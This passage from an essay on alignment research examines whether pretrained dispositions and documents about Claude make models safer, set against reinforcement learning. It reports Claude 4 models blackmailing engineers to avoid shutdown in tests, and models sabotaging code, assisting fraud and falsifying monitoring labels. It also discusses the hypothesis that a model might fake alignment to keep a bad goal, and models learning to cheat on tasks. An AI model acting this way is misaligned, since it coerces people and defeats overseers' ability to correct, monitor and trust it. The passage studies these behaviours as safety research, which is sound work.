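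But repeating a method doesn't guarantee the same result, because documents about Claude can improve Claude's behavior only if the model applies them to itself. Kutasov and colleagues found that models answer differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think, and the gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5. If more RL widened this gap, further documents might teach a model facts about Claude without changing what it does. Measuring the gap at several points during RL would show developers early on whether it was widening. Byrnes has a similar objection to character training. He expects it to stop working once a model has moved far enough from the human patterns that give words like "honest" their force.

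### Whether the pretrained starting point was ever safe

Some critics doubt that pretrained dispositions were ever worth relying on, and Anthropic's diagnosis of Claude 4 gives them some support. In tests, models of that generation sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that task rewards probably did not cause this. Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools, so when the model had to act as an agent, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

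The model seemed to treat the test as the opening of a dramatic story and to behave the way AIs do in such stories. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. If this interpretation is right, the pretrained disposition was the cause of the bad behavior, and training that overwrote it would have helped.

In July 2026, Anthropic described cases in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels used to monitor AI. These cases show that models trained with current methods can still engage in serious misconduct, but not whether pretraining or RL was responsible.

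Defenders of the pretrained starting point can accept all this and reply that the alternatives are worse. A pretrained model already has a concept of honesty that developers can appeal to, which an agent trained by RL alone lacks at the start. Developers can also change how a pretrained model expects AIs to behave with little effort. In Anthropic's experiments, training on a large set of documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% before any RL. The stories were not specifically about blackmail.

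Tice and colleagues also argue that a model might acquire a bad goal early in post-training, recognize that further training would remove it, and pretend to be aligned to keep it. They suggest that a model that starts close to the intended values may be less likely to acquire such a goal. They have not tested this, and they note that researchers still know little about how language models form goals.

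The reply is a persuasive reason to improve the starting point, but it doesn't show that a better starting point is enough. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods can't replace good RL training, and they don't claim that documents or stories would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that encourage it.
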